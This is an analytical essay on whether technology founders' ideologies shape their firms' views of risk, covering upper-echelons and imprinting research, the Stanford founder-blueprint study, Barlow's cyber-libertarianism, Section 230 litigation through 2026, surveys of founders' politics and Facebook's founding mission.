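# How Founder Ideologies Shaped Safety Attitudes at Technology Firms

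## How a founder's beliefs can shape a firm's view of risk

Technology founders have often held strong views about the state, markets and technical progress, and their companies have differed in which dangers they took seriously. Four worldviews stand out. Cyber-libertarians want users and markets to govern computer networks, with little or no role for the state. Cypherpunks, whose movement began in the early 1990s, set out to protect privacy and limit state power through cryptography. Techno-optimists see technical progress as the main source of human welfare, so they consider slowing it a serious harm. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, which has led some of them to worry about human extinction.

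People disagree about whether founders' beliefs changed what their companies did. A founder who sells encryption has good commercial reasons to praise privacy, and a sceptic can explain almost any founder's stated beliefs in a similar way. To settle the question, we need to define a founder's belief and a firm's attitude to safety, and explain how the first could influence the second.

### Belief, interest and image

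A founder's ideology is a set of connected beliefs about what is good, how the world works and who should decide, which the founder applies across issues and over time. Opposition to a tax is only an opinion on its own, but it is part of an ideology if the founder also distrusts the central bank, refuses to store customers' addresses and has argued for all three positions since university.

Self-interest is whatever makes the founder richer, more powerful or more secure. It often leads to the same decisions as belief, so the two are hard to separate. Company culture is the staff's shared habits and expectations, which may come from the founder, a profession or an industry. Public relations is what a firm tells outsiders to win their good opinion. A founder's speech may be sincere and also serve that purpose, so speeches alone are weak evidence of ideology.

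A firm's safety attitude consists of which harms it recognises, how it ranks them, which remedy it trusts, and who it thinks should decide. Suppose the police tell Heron, a fictional messaging company, that fraudsters are using its app to rob pensioners. Heron's founder thinks governments do more damage than criminals. Her managers recognise two harms, the fraud and the chance that a government will one day demand everyone's messages. They rank the second higher because a leak of those messages could not be undone. They trust encryption that prevents even Heron from reading messages, and they leave users to decide whether to block strangers.

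Tomas has the same app and customers and receives the same police letter, but he thinks that strong institutions protect weak people. His managers list the fraud, and also the harassment that Ines's team had attributed to bad manners. Government demands barely appear on their list. The managers rank harms by the number of victims, hire moderators, scan messages for known scams, and want a regulator to set rules for every messaging app.

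Both founders care about safety, but nobody can say which of them cares more without specifying the harm. Each policy also happens to benefit the founder's own firm. Ines saves on moderators' wages, and Tomas's rules would burden smaller rivals most.

### Choosing what to fear

Two intelligent people can see different dangers in the same app. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined why people differ in this way. They started from the point that nobody can know every danger, so everybody has to guard against some and neglect the rest. One of their cases was a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as the dangers to worry about.

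Douglas and Wildavsky argued that a group picks the dangers that help to hold it together. In a September 1982 review of their book for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking retold their example of the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda. The Hima believe that their cows will suffer if a Hima who has eaten vegetables drinks milk without first fasting for twelve hours and undergoing a purge. Neighbouring farmers therefore cannot keep cows, and the Hima stay separate and in charge of the herds. Douglas and Wildavsky also applied the idea to American environmental groups. They argued that a voluntary group of equals tends to fall apart, and that believing a corrupt outside world is causing vast, irreversible damage gives its members a reason to stay. Ranks and rules hold a hierarchical organisation together, and its members worry more about threats to its structure.

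The original argument is about voluntary groups, not companies. Like members of those groups, a start-up's staff can leave, and a danger that the firm exists to fight may help to keep them. This extension of the argument needs evidence from companies.

Hacking's main objection was that some pollution is real. Vegetables in a herder's stomach do not generally make cows sick, but most industrial pollutants cause discomfort or disease. He cited a British government report that estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at a gas-processing site on the Thames, and asked whether anyone needed sociology to explain the fear. He also called the book's theoretical map "scanty and ill-tested".

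The same objection applies to founders. Explaining why a founder noticed a danger does not establish whether the danger is real, and sometimes the best explanation for the worry is that the founder looked at the evidence. The objection still leaves room for a weaker version of Douglas and Wildavsky's claim, that the facts alone rarely settle how to rank risks.

### From one person's values to a firm's habits

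The management scholars Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed in *Upper Echelons* that the background characteristics of top managers partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance. Hambrick's *Upper echelons theory* (2007) restates the mechanism, which is that executives' experiences, values and personalities influence how they interpret a situation, and therefore what they choose. On this account, Ines's principles already influence her when she decides what the police letter is about.

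In a later summary, also titled *Upper echelons theory*, Hambrick wrote that dozens of studies had confirmed the theory's basic logic. Newcastle University's *Upper echelons theory* explains that the theory treats observable traits such as age and education as reflections of values. These traits are crude measures, since two people of the same age with the same degree can believe opposite things. Studies of executives' political leanings come closer to measuring belief.

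Upper-echelons theory covers any executive in office. Founders may also shape a firm through imprinting, the lasting effect of its founding conditions. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed in 1965 that organisations take on features of the time and circumstances in which they begin, and keep many of them after the circumstances change. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, traced an example through the archives of Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments, from 1846 to 1990. Carl Zeiss and his partner Ernst Abbe insisted on high precision and on designing microscopes from scientific principles, and they passed this on through early decisions, teaching, personal example and written rules. After the Second World War, the firm had lost its technical drawings and many of its people and had split between East and West Germany, yet the western half rebuilt parts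 of the old organisation. Becker chose Zeiss as an extreme case, so the study shows how imprinting can work but provides little evidence of how often it occurs.

The best source on frequency is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron, Diane Burton and Michael Hannan ran from 1994. They studied Silicon Valley technology firms that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports that they identified 676 eligible firms, approached 250 and persuaded 100 to take part. Later recruitment raised the sample to 177 independent firms, according to *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006).

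Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had had an organisational model or blueprint in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. About two thirds of the first 100 founders could describe some kind of blueprint for managing people. (One of the others replied that models were "a source of failure for start-ups".) The researchers then coded the answers by what was supposed to attach employees to the firm, what the firm hired for, and how it controlled the work. Of 36 possible combinations, five recurred often enough to earn names. Hannan and colleagues had both interviews for 156 firms:

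| Founder's blueprint | What attaches employees | Hired for | Control of work | Founders | Firms whose chief executive held the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Belonging ("love") | Fit | Peers | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
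| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 | 48 |

The founder's and chief executive's blueprints matched in 94 firms, or 60%. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because it includes 48 firms in which both people fell into the leftover category. Among the 86 founders with one of the five named blueprints, 46, or 53%, had a chief executive who shared it. The most common switch was from engineering to bureaucracy, which happened in 12 firms.

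Founding ideas also lasted much better where insiders stayed in control. Sixty of the 156 firms had brought in a chief executive from outside, and by the researchers' stricter measure the blueprint had changed in 42 of them. It had changed in only 33 of the 96 firms without an outsider. Outsiders may bring new ideas, or boards may hire them when they already want a change.

Changing the blueprint tripled a firm's risk of failure, other things equal, while hiring an outside chief executive made no appreciable difference by itself. The estimate rests on only 28 failures among 154 firms. Founders may also have adjusted their recollections to fit the present, but Hannan and colleagues found some evidence against this. The blueprints founders recalled predicted how much administration a firm later had, while those described by current chief executives did not. If people had been fitting their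 accounts to the present, the chief executives' answers should have been the better match.

The project's larger limitation for the question of safety is that the Stanford researchers asked founders about managing employees and did not ask what they feared. The findings make it plausible that a founder's ideas about danger last as ideas about management do, but the project did not test this.

### Routes from belief to practice

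A founder's beliefs first shape a firm's view of risk through hiring. A founder who hires people for their values gets colleagues who notice the same dangers, and those colleagues interview the next candidates. Where peers control the work, they also enforce the shared view without instruction from the top. One founder told Baron and colleagues that the firm wanted "no Valley job hoppers" and cared as much about how people would fit together as about technical ability. This effect is probably less common than it looks, since only 11 of the 156 founders in the Stanford sample held the full commitment blueprint and many more hired for skill. Hiring for values may also be good business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* reports that firms founded on the commitment model were the most likely in the sample to go public.

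Investors can undo the effects of a founder's hiring. Rigoglioso (2007), summarising the project for Stanford's business school, noted that some ventures adopted tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from interviews. Still, it shows that a founder with unusual beliefs needs backers who either share those beliefs or lack the power to overrule the founder.

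Founders keep control of a company mainly through voting rights. Shares normally carry one vote each, so founders who sell most of a company lose control of it. A dual-class structure prevents this by giving founders a separate class of shares with a majority of the votes, while outside investors buy ordinary shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

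Mark Zuckerberg, the co-founder of Facebook, holds more than 61% of the votes at its parent company, Meta, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI. In May 2024, almost 60% of the votes from shareholders outside Meta's leadership favoured a separate proposal to let the lead independent director put items on the board's agenda even if Zuckerberg objected. That proposal failed because Zuckerberg voted against it, the shareholder group SHARE reported.

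Founder control does not explain every such defeat. *Meta AGM Results* reports that in 2026 a proposal on the dual-class structure received 26.5% of the vote and one on child safety and executive pay received 3.4%. If Zuckerberg cast about 61% of the votes against both, the first won roughly two thirds of everyone else's votes and the second won less than a tenth. His shares decided the first result, but the child-safety proposal would have lost without them.

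Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has separated votes from money almost completely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2% of the firm, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that, under the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and no claim on profits. If most of them cannot agree how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the holding company. This arrangement protects whatever the founders want, whether that is a principle or their own position.

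A corporate charter, the legal document that sets up a company, can bind people who never met the founders. It can commit the firm to a purpose besides profit and specify who elects the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a charter amendment that created a class of stock for an independent trust. According to Lichtenberg, the trust's share elects a majority of the board and has no expiry date. But people with enough votes can amend a charter, as happened here, so the protection depends on the rules for changing it.

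The last route is the founder's control over what staff may say. Decision-makers cannot rank a harm they never hear about, and founders have a large say in whether employees may study the damage a product does, argue about it internally or publish what they find. *Dual class capital structure at Meta*, an earlier shareholder proposal on PRI's website, quotes Frances Haugen, a former employee who accused the company of hiding internal research on its products' harms from the public and from officials. Haugen added that nobody was holding Zuckerberg accountable "but himself". This is an accusation, cited by investors who wanted more votes, and self-interest would also lead a firm to hide damaging research. It shows how this route could work, but not what motivated the founder.

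### Four tests of whether belief mattered

A founder can use any of these routes to serve self-interest as easily as to act on conviction, so finding that a founder controlled a firm does little to show which one shaped its view of risk. Four tests help to distinguish the two.

One test of a founder's sincerity is whether the belief came before the financial interest. A founder who argued for a position years before having a business that profited from it did not invent it for the business. Dated essays, emails and early rules are much better evidence of this than interviews given after success. But because people choose businesses that suit their beliefs, even a good record can't show whether belief or income is behind a founder's later positions. An early cypherpunk who later sells encryption passes the test, for example, but from then on has both ideological and financial reasons to support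 encryption.

Another test is whether the firm gave something up by acting on the belief, such as by refusing revenue or delaying a product. The loss has to be substantial, and the firm must not have expected to recover it through a better reputation or easier hiring. A founder's personal sacrifice is weaker evidence about the firm. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledges make greed a less plausible explanation of their conduct, but they don't show that the company gave up any business.

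Comparing similar firms gives better evidence of whether a founder's beliefs affect a firm's conduct. If two firms sell similar products in the same years under the same laws, but their founders hold different beliefs, any difference in their conduct is hard to attribute to the market. The Stanford researchers applied this reasoning by studying firms in one region and one broad sector. Comparison is less reliable when there are only a few firms, because any two will also differ in size, funding and customers.

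The remaining test is whether the practice survived a change of incentives, such as a new source of revenue, a threatening competitor, or a government that starts to reward the opposite behaviour. A commitment that disappears as soon as incentives turn against it probably never had much influence on the firm's decisions. Survival is harder to interpret, because a firm may keep a practice that no one there still believes in if changing it is dangerous. Hannan and colleagues found that firms that dropped their founder's blueprint ran three times the risk of failure.

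## Cyber-libertarianism and the first fights over internet regulation

Cyber-libertarianism has roots in the American counterculture of the 1960s. The historian Fred Turner traced the connection in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) summarises his account, which centres on Stewart Brand and the people around his *Whole Earth Catalog*. From 1968 Brand's catalogue offered tools to people who wanted to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings. His network later had close ties to the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists worked on early personal computers, the online community The WELL, and *Wired*, the magazine Louis Rossetto founded and edited.

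Turner argues that hippies came to inspire a business philosophy because many of them had never wanted to take control of the state. Student radicals marched and organised, while the people who left for communes hoped that better tools and a change of consciousness would make politics unnecessary. That hope transferred easily to computers. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, had objected in 1996 that technological utopianism hardly defined the movement. He may well be right about the counterculture as a whole, but Turner's argument depends on only one influential network within it.

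### Barlow's case against government online

John Perry Barlow, a former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, wrote the best-known statement of cyber-libertarianism. He had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil-liberties group. On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which included new criminal penalties for indecency online. Barlow, who was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, dated his reply the same day. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) told the governments of the industrial world to leave the internet alone. In his covering email, Barlow complained that people now risked a $250,000 penalty for swearing online or discussing abortion openly. The declaration spread rapidly, according to Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*.

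Barlow's argument has three premises: governments cannot enforce their rules online, they have no right to rule there because nobody online consented, and users can govern themselves. The first premise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, because Barlow would have had no need to ask governments to leave if they could not enforce their rules.

He reasoned that law ultimately depends on physical force, and that online identities have no bodies to arrest. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu answered him in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They pointed out that internet users do have bodies, and that the companies serving them have offices, cables, staff and bank accounts inside some country. A government that cannot find an anonymous user can put pressure on those companies instead. One of their main examples was a case in which a Paris judge ordered Yahoo in 2000 to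 stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were, but experts advised the court that network addresses would identify about 70% of the French ones. Yahoo faced daily fines and had assets in France, and it soon banned the items from its auctions.

Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, had already argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that the features which frustrated governments were design choices. He compared two university networks of the 1990s. At Chicago anyone could plug in a machine anonymously, while Harvard admitted only registered machines and could trace what their users did. A government that wants enforceable rules can make companies build networks more like Harvard's. Hepp and colleagues describe two later cases in which states used their power effectively. The European Union's data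 protection law changed how Californian platforms behave, and China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, kept American platforms from dominating the country while domestic ones grew. Enforcement is still imperfect, and a small country has little leverage over a large firm, but Barlow's argument required enforcement to be impossible.

Barlow's argument from consent borrows from the American Declaration of Independence. Governments need the consent of the governed, and he wrote that they had "neither solicited nor received" it from people online. But in the same text he accepted that governments would go on ruling people's bodies by consent. Victims of online fraud lose real money, and people threatened by email have home addresses, so it is hard to see why that consent should not also apply online. Barlow had no mandate from internet users either, and he admitted that they had not elected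 anyone.

His point about consent is stronger across borders. Americans who sold goods on Yahoo had never voted for French law, but a French court's order changed what they could sell. Goldsmith and Wu answer that a firm can apply different rules in different countries, which is what the court had asked Yahoo to do.

Barlow hoped that order would emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and the Golden Rule. Early online communities did settle many disputes informally, but members rarely owned the communities. In an interview in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), the British critic Richard Barbrook called The WELL a "benevolent dictatorship" that operated like a collective although somebody owned it. Friends who worked on the free operating system Linux had told him that it would have fallen apart as a pure cooperative, and that they preferred to have somebody in the background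 who could take charge if necessary.

Lessig gives a more general reason to doubt that users will govern themselves. Software determines what people can do online, so whoever controls the software sets many of the rules. One of his examples was America Online (AOL), which limited its chat rooms to 23 people, making it difficult for subscribers to gather and complain about the company. *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022) describes how the imagined space for conversation without government turned into largely unregulated social media platforms. This left the platforms' owners in charge, and at many of these companies the most powerful owner was the founder.

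### Indecency, immunity and a default for firms

The law that angered Barlow was the Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act. It made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send "indecent" messages to a minor or display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued, and the Supreme Court struck down both bans in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997.

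Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the terms were vague. He added that speakers usually could not tell which of their readers were minors, so they could obey the law only by suppressing speech that adults had a right to exchange. The government had compared the internet to broadcasting, where American courts allow stricter rules. The Court rejected the comparison, partly because online space is not scarce in the way broadcast frequencies are.

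Barlow's side had won, but on different grounds from the ones he had argued. The judges protected online speech by applying the US Constitution, and they took the government's authority online for granted. Part of their reasoning depended on the technology of the day. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, suggested that age checks might one day allow the law to keep minors out of adult areas online. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages.

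*Reno* left Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act untouched. That section was a response to two court decisions about defamation. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe, which did not review its users' posts, like a bookshop that cannot know the contents of every book. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which removed offensive posts to keep its service suitable for families, was a publisher and therefore responsible for the posts it had missed. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit appeal about social media, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote, quoting an earlier ruling, that such decisions had created "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content".

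Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post, and it also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that companies remain responsible for information they develop themselves. The protection also does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since a later amendment, certain sex-trafficking claims.

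In April 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats, and later sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts and refusing to publish a retraction. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL, even though the posts appeared before the law existed and Zeran had repeatedly told the company about them.

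The decision helped establish the default that American internet firms were liable for their own words, but seldom for what their users did to one another. The victim could sue whoever had written the post, if anyone could find that person, and the firm could choose whether to help.

Copyright shows how much the legal default mattered. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, and a 1998 law protected firms that hosted users' files from copyright damages only if, among other conditions, they removed infringing files after a complaint. Companies that could legally ignore a complaint about defamation therefore built systems to handle complaints about copied songs. Their liability explains this difference in effort without assuming that their founders thought piracy was worse than harassment.

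Barlow denounced the Telecommunications Act as an invasion of cyberspace, but the same federal statute included Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws and gives American platforms much of their freedom from lawsuits.

### Section 230 in 2026

Section 230 was still in force when Judge Nguyen's court considered it in August 2026, although judges had narrowed its protection. Many plaintiffs now sue over a product's design rather than particular posts. In thousands of cases before a federal court in California, individuals, school districts and state attorneys general accuse Meta and other companies of harming young users. The allegations against Meta include encouraging addictive behaviour, failing to verify ages and amplifying harmful content. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed.

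Meta appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 protects a company from being sued at all and that a trial would destroy this protection. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal. Nguyen wrote that the law provides a defence to liability, not immunity from suit, so a company that loses an early motion must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing.

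Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the whole point of the law is to end weak cases early. If websites have to pay for years of litigation, he wrote, many will delete users' posts to avoid the expense. EFF, the group that Barlow co-founded, called the result absurd. The ruling is narrower than these reactions suggest, because a trial judge can still use Section 230 to dismiss a case at the start, and a company can still ask for permission to appeal early. But if a judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case, a small forum is less able than Meta to afford the litigation that follows.

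Another dispute is whether Section 230 protects algorithms that choose what each user sees. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law did not bar a claim over a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to a child, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. Two judges in other litigation, Berzon and Nelson, would also exclude personalised algorithms from the law's protection, according to AEI, a think tank. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, contrasts *Anderson* with rulings more favourable to platforms.

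Meta has asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) arose from a case in Nevada, and MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) describes another petition, challenging a Massachusetts decision that let the state sue over design features. Platforms still win some of these cases. In May 2026 the Court left in place a ruling that Section 230 protected X, formerly Twitter, from claims over child pornography on its service, as *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

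Politicians from both parties want to replace Section 230, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Congress' *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the law two years after the bill's enactment. Senator Dick Durbin's office (2025) presented the bill as a way for exploited children and their parents to take companies to court. In the House, Harriet Hageman proposed an earlier expiry date, the end of 2026, in the U.S. Congress' *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) because she thought platforms removed too much. Congresswoman Hageman's office accused them of a liberal bias and said that a deadline would force Congress to debate a rule under which they could remove only unlawful content.

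### The Californian Ideology and the question of public money

Critics of cyber-libertarianism began writing before Barlow did. In September 1995 Barbrook and Andy Cameron, colleagues at the University of Westminster, published "The Californian Ideology" in the London magazine *Mute*. They described a "hybrid faith" that combined the freedom of the hippies with the ambition of young professionals. Its hope for an electronic agora where everyone could speak came from the New Left, and its hope for an electronic marketplace where anyone could get rich came from the New Right. Believers in either expected information technology to empower individuals and shrink the state. Barbrook and Cameron thought this mixture appealed especially to well-paid technicians and designers, who could feel rebellious while working for large companies.

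They also accused the industry of forgetting that American taxpayers had funded much of the early work on computers and networks, largely through the military and research budgets. Admirers of Silicon Valley gave the credit to entrepreneurs. Barlow overlooked this funding a few months later, when he told governments that they could not build cyberspace "as though it were a public construction project". According to Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet, credits a military research laboratory with funding an early prototype and publicly supported universities with expanding it.

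The charge is historically accurate, and it weakens any claim that the internet grew without the state. But it does not establish that the state should regulate what people say online, just as a public grant to a novelist does not entitle officials to edit the novel.

Barbrook and Cameron praised Minitel, a French network that began in 1981, as an alternative to the Californian model. The national telephone company gave away terminals, which quickly created enough users to make the service worthwhile. Rossetto, replying in *Mute*, called their argument an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". He said that new technologies become affordable because rich early customers pay high prices for them. His explanation fits many consumer products, but Minitel reached the public through free terminals, and the internet's first customers were not rich consumers either.

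The Italian writer Franco Berardi objected on different grounds, arguing that Europe's technological backwardness reflected poorly on state intervention. Celia Pearce, a game designer, agreed with much of the diagnosis but disputed the portrayal of the people involved, emphasising the personal risks they took and their habit of sharing whatever they had just learned.

Barbrook later told Schneider that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's degree to do research in the Bay Area, so they relied on books, magazines and the internet. Their essay is therefore better evidence about *Wired* than about founders, few of whom wrote manifestos.

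### Are technology founders libertarians?

Two decades later, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed technology founders and chief executives for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. In February 2017 they approached 4,245 people and received 691 responses, a rate of 16%. They excluded 88 people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, which left about 600. Most of the respondents were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion. Companies that had since shut down were under-represented.

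In the same week the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors, with extra weight on the largest, and 1,636 members of the public. All three groups answered a question about whether the government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes:

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
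| Technology founders and executives | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

The founders' support for redistribution is very unlike libertarianism. About 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, 76% supported higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, and 59% wanted more federal spending on the poor. Only 23.5% agreed that government should do nothing beyond national defence and police protection, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and 5.1% of Democratic donors. In the 2016 election, 75.2% of the founders supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8% supported Donald Trump.

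On regulation, the same people resembled Republican donors. Of them, 82% said it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like taxis. They also wanted labour unions to lose influence (74%, compared with 18% of Democratic donors and 33% of Democrats in the public). Gelfand's interview with Broockman and Malhotra, *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (2020), uses a label that fits this combination better than "libertarian" does.

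Business owners have an interest in lighter regulation, so Broockman and colleagues tried to separate the founders' principles from their industry's financial interests. They asked a random half of each group whether Uber was right to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether florists were right to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93% called Uber's practice fair and 96% said the same of the florists. Among the public, majorities of both parties' supporters thought the florists' practice was unfair. The founders' answers about florists probably reflect a general belief about markets, since few technology founders profit from flower sales.

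In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording of a claim that government regulation does more harm than good. Founders agreed more strongly when the claim mentioned the technology industry, but Democratic donors shifted at least as much. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers added a third comparison, which covered six industries. Founders were more opposed than Democrats to regulating oil, finance and health insurance, and the gap was hardly any wider for drones, self-driving cars and internet data.

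These results make pure self-interest an unlikely explanation, but the founders' hostility to regulation was narrower than it first appears. On a four-point scale of agreement with a claim about regulation that mentioned no particular industry, founders averaged 2.61 and Democrats in the public averaged 2.58. The two groups differed much more on firing workers and on unions, where an employer's interests are most direct.

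In a 2018 survey of Stanford undergraduates, 57% of computer science students wanted redistribution without tight regulation, close to the founders' 60.1%, while only 39% of biology students did. Most of the computer science students had not yet started a company, so these beliefs probably came before the financial interest, although students can anticipate the careers they want. On unions, however, the computer science students resembled other Democrats, so founders may have acquired their views on unions by employing people.

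Founders' party loyalties have since become harder to summarise, at least among the richest. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had founded software companies before starting a venture capital firm, backed Trump. They objected to the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency and AI, and to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election.

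By 2026 founders were also funding opposite sides of the debate over AI laws. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, financed a political group that opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. A few billionaires and one company are too small a sample to update percentages from a survey of 600 people. The break over cryptocurrency and AI fits the 2017 results, because founders already disagreed with the Democratic Party on regulation. The objection to the tax fits them less well and looks more like self-interest.

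### Which dangers came first

The best evidence for the cyber-libertarian view of safety comes from the arguments of the 1990s, because Broockman and colleagues did not ask founders how they ranked censorship against harassment. Barlow and his allies worried most about censorship, followed closely by government surveillance. The cypherpunks, for example, were fighting the Clipper chip, a plan to give officials access to encrypted telephone calls. Harm between users ranked much lower. Barlow told governments that many of the problems they saw online "don't exist", and that users would deal with any real ones. He also doubted that anyone could remove harmful speech without damaging the rest because, he wrote, nobody could separate "the air that chokes from the air upon which wings beat".

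This ranking was easier to defend in 1996 than later. Relatively few people were online, most of them could easily leave an unpleasant forum, and Congress had just threatened speakers with prison. The argument for leaving users to protect themselves is weaker when a teenager's whole class is on the same app, or when a stranger can publish somebody's home address to millions of people.

Cyber-libertarians favoured filters, parental controls and the freedom to go elsewhere as remedies. Congress adopted part of this approach in Section 230, whose stated aims include giving users more control over the information they receive and helping parents restrict what their children see. Cox and Wyden also wanted companies to moderate content, a remedy cyber-libertarians trusted less.

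Barlow did not run a platform, so he had no profits at stake when he ranked censorship as a greater threat than harm between users. For founders who did run platforms, this ranking was also the cheapest. A censorship law threatened their product, while harm between users cost them little in court and preventing it would cost a great deal in moderators' wages. Section 230 protected firms whether they removed abuse or left it up, so founders with different beliefs could run similar services under the same law and treat their users' complaints quite differently.

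## Free expression and connection as founding goals at social media firms

Mark Zuckerberg and others founded Facebook in 2004, and Jack Dorsey and others founded Twitter in 2006. Both companies grew up under this legal protection. Their leaders often explained what they would and would not police by appealing to the belief that more speech corrects bad speech or the belief that connecting people is good in itself.

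### What the two beliefs claim

American defenders of free speech often cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, provided there is time for discussion to expose it. Those who apply this argument to social networks expect that people who see a false or hateful post will also see replies to it before it does much damage, and that most will judge sensibly between them. They also argue that answering bad posts does less harm than removing them, because moderators make mistakes and may favour the powerful.

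This argument would fail if lies regularly spread faster than the truth, or if abuse silenced the people best placed to reply. In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a study in *Science* of about 126,000 stories that had spread on Twitter since 2006. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false stories, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. This is a problem for an argument that depends on the truth reaching people in time, although the sample includes only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, and the result doesn't establish that moderators would do better.

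A modest version of the belief in connection is that connecting people usually makes them better informed, happier and more sympathetic to one another, which evidence could refute. A stronger version is that connection is worth having whatever its consequences. Evidence about consequences could not refute this version, but anyone who holds it still has to explain why connection should outweigh, for example, a person's life.

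The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American users to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported slightly greater well-being (0.09 standard deviations) and spent more time with friends and family, but they knew less about the news. This suggests that Facebook did a little harm and some good to the average adult user. The results don't show how it affected teenagers or countries at risk of mass violence.

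### Facebook's mission and motto

In *Facebook IPO*, his letter to prospective investors, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that Facebook existed to make the world "more open and connected". He argued that people who share more come to understand one another's lives better, and that governments become more responsive when citizens can speak without intermediaries. He also said that the company made money to build better services, not the other way round.

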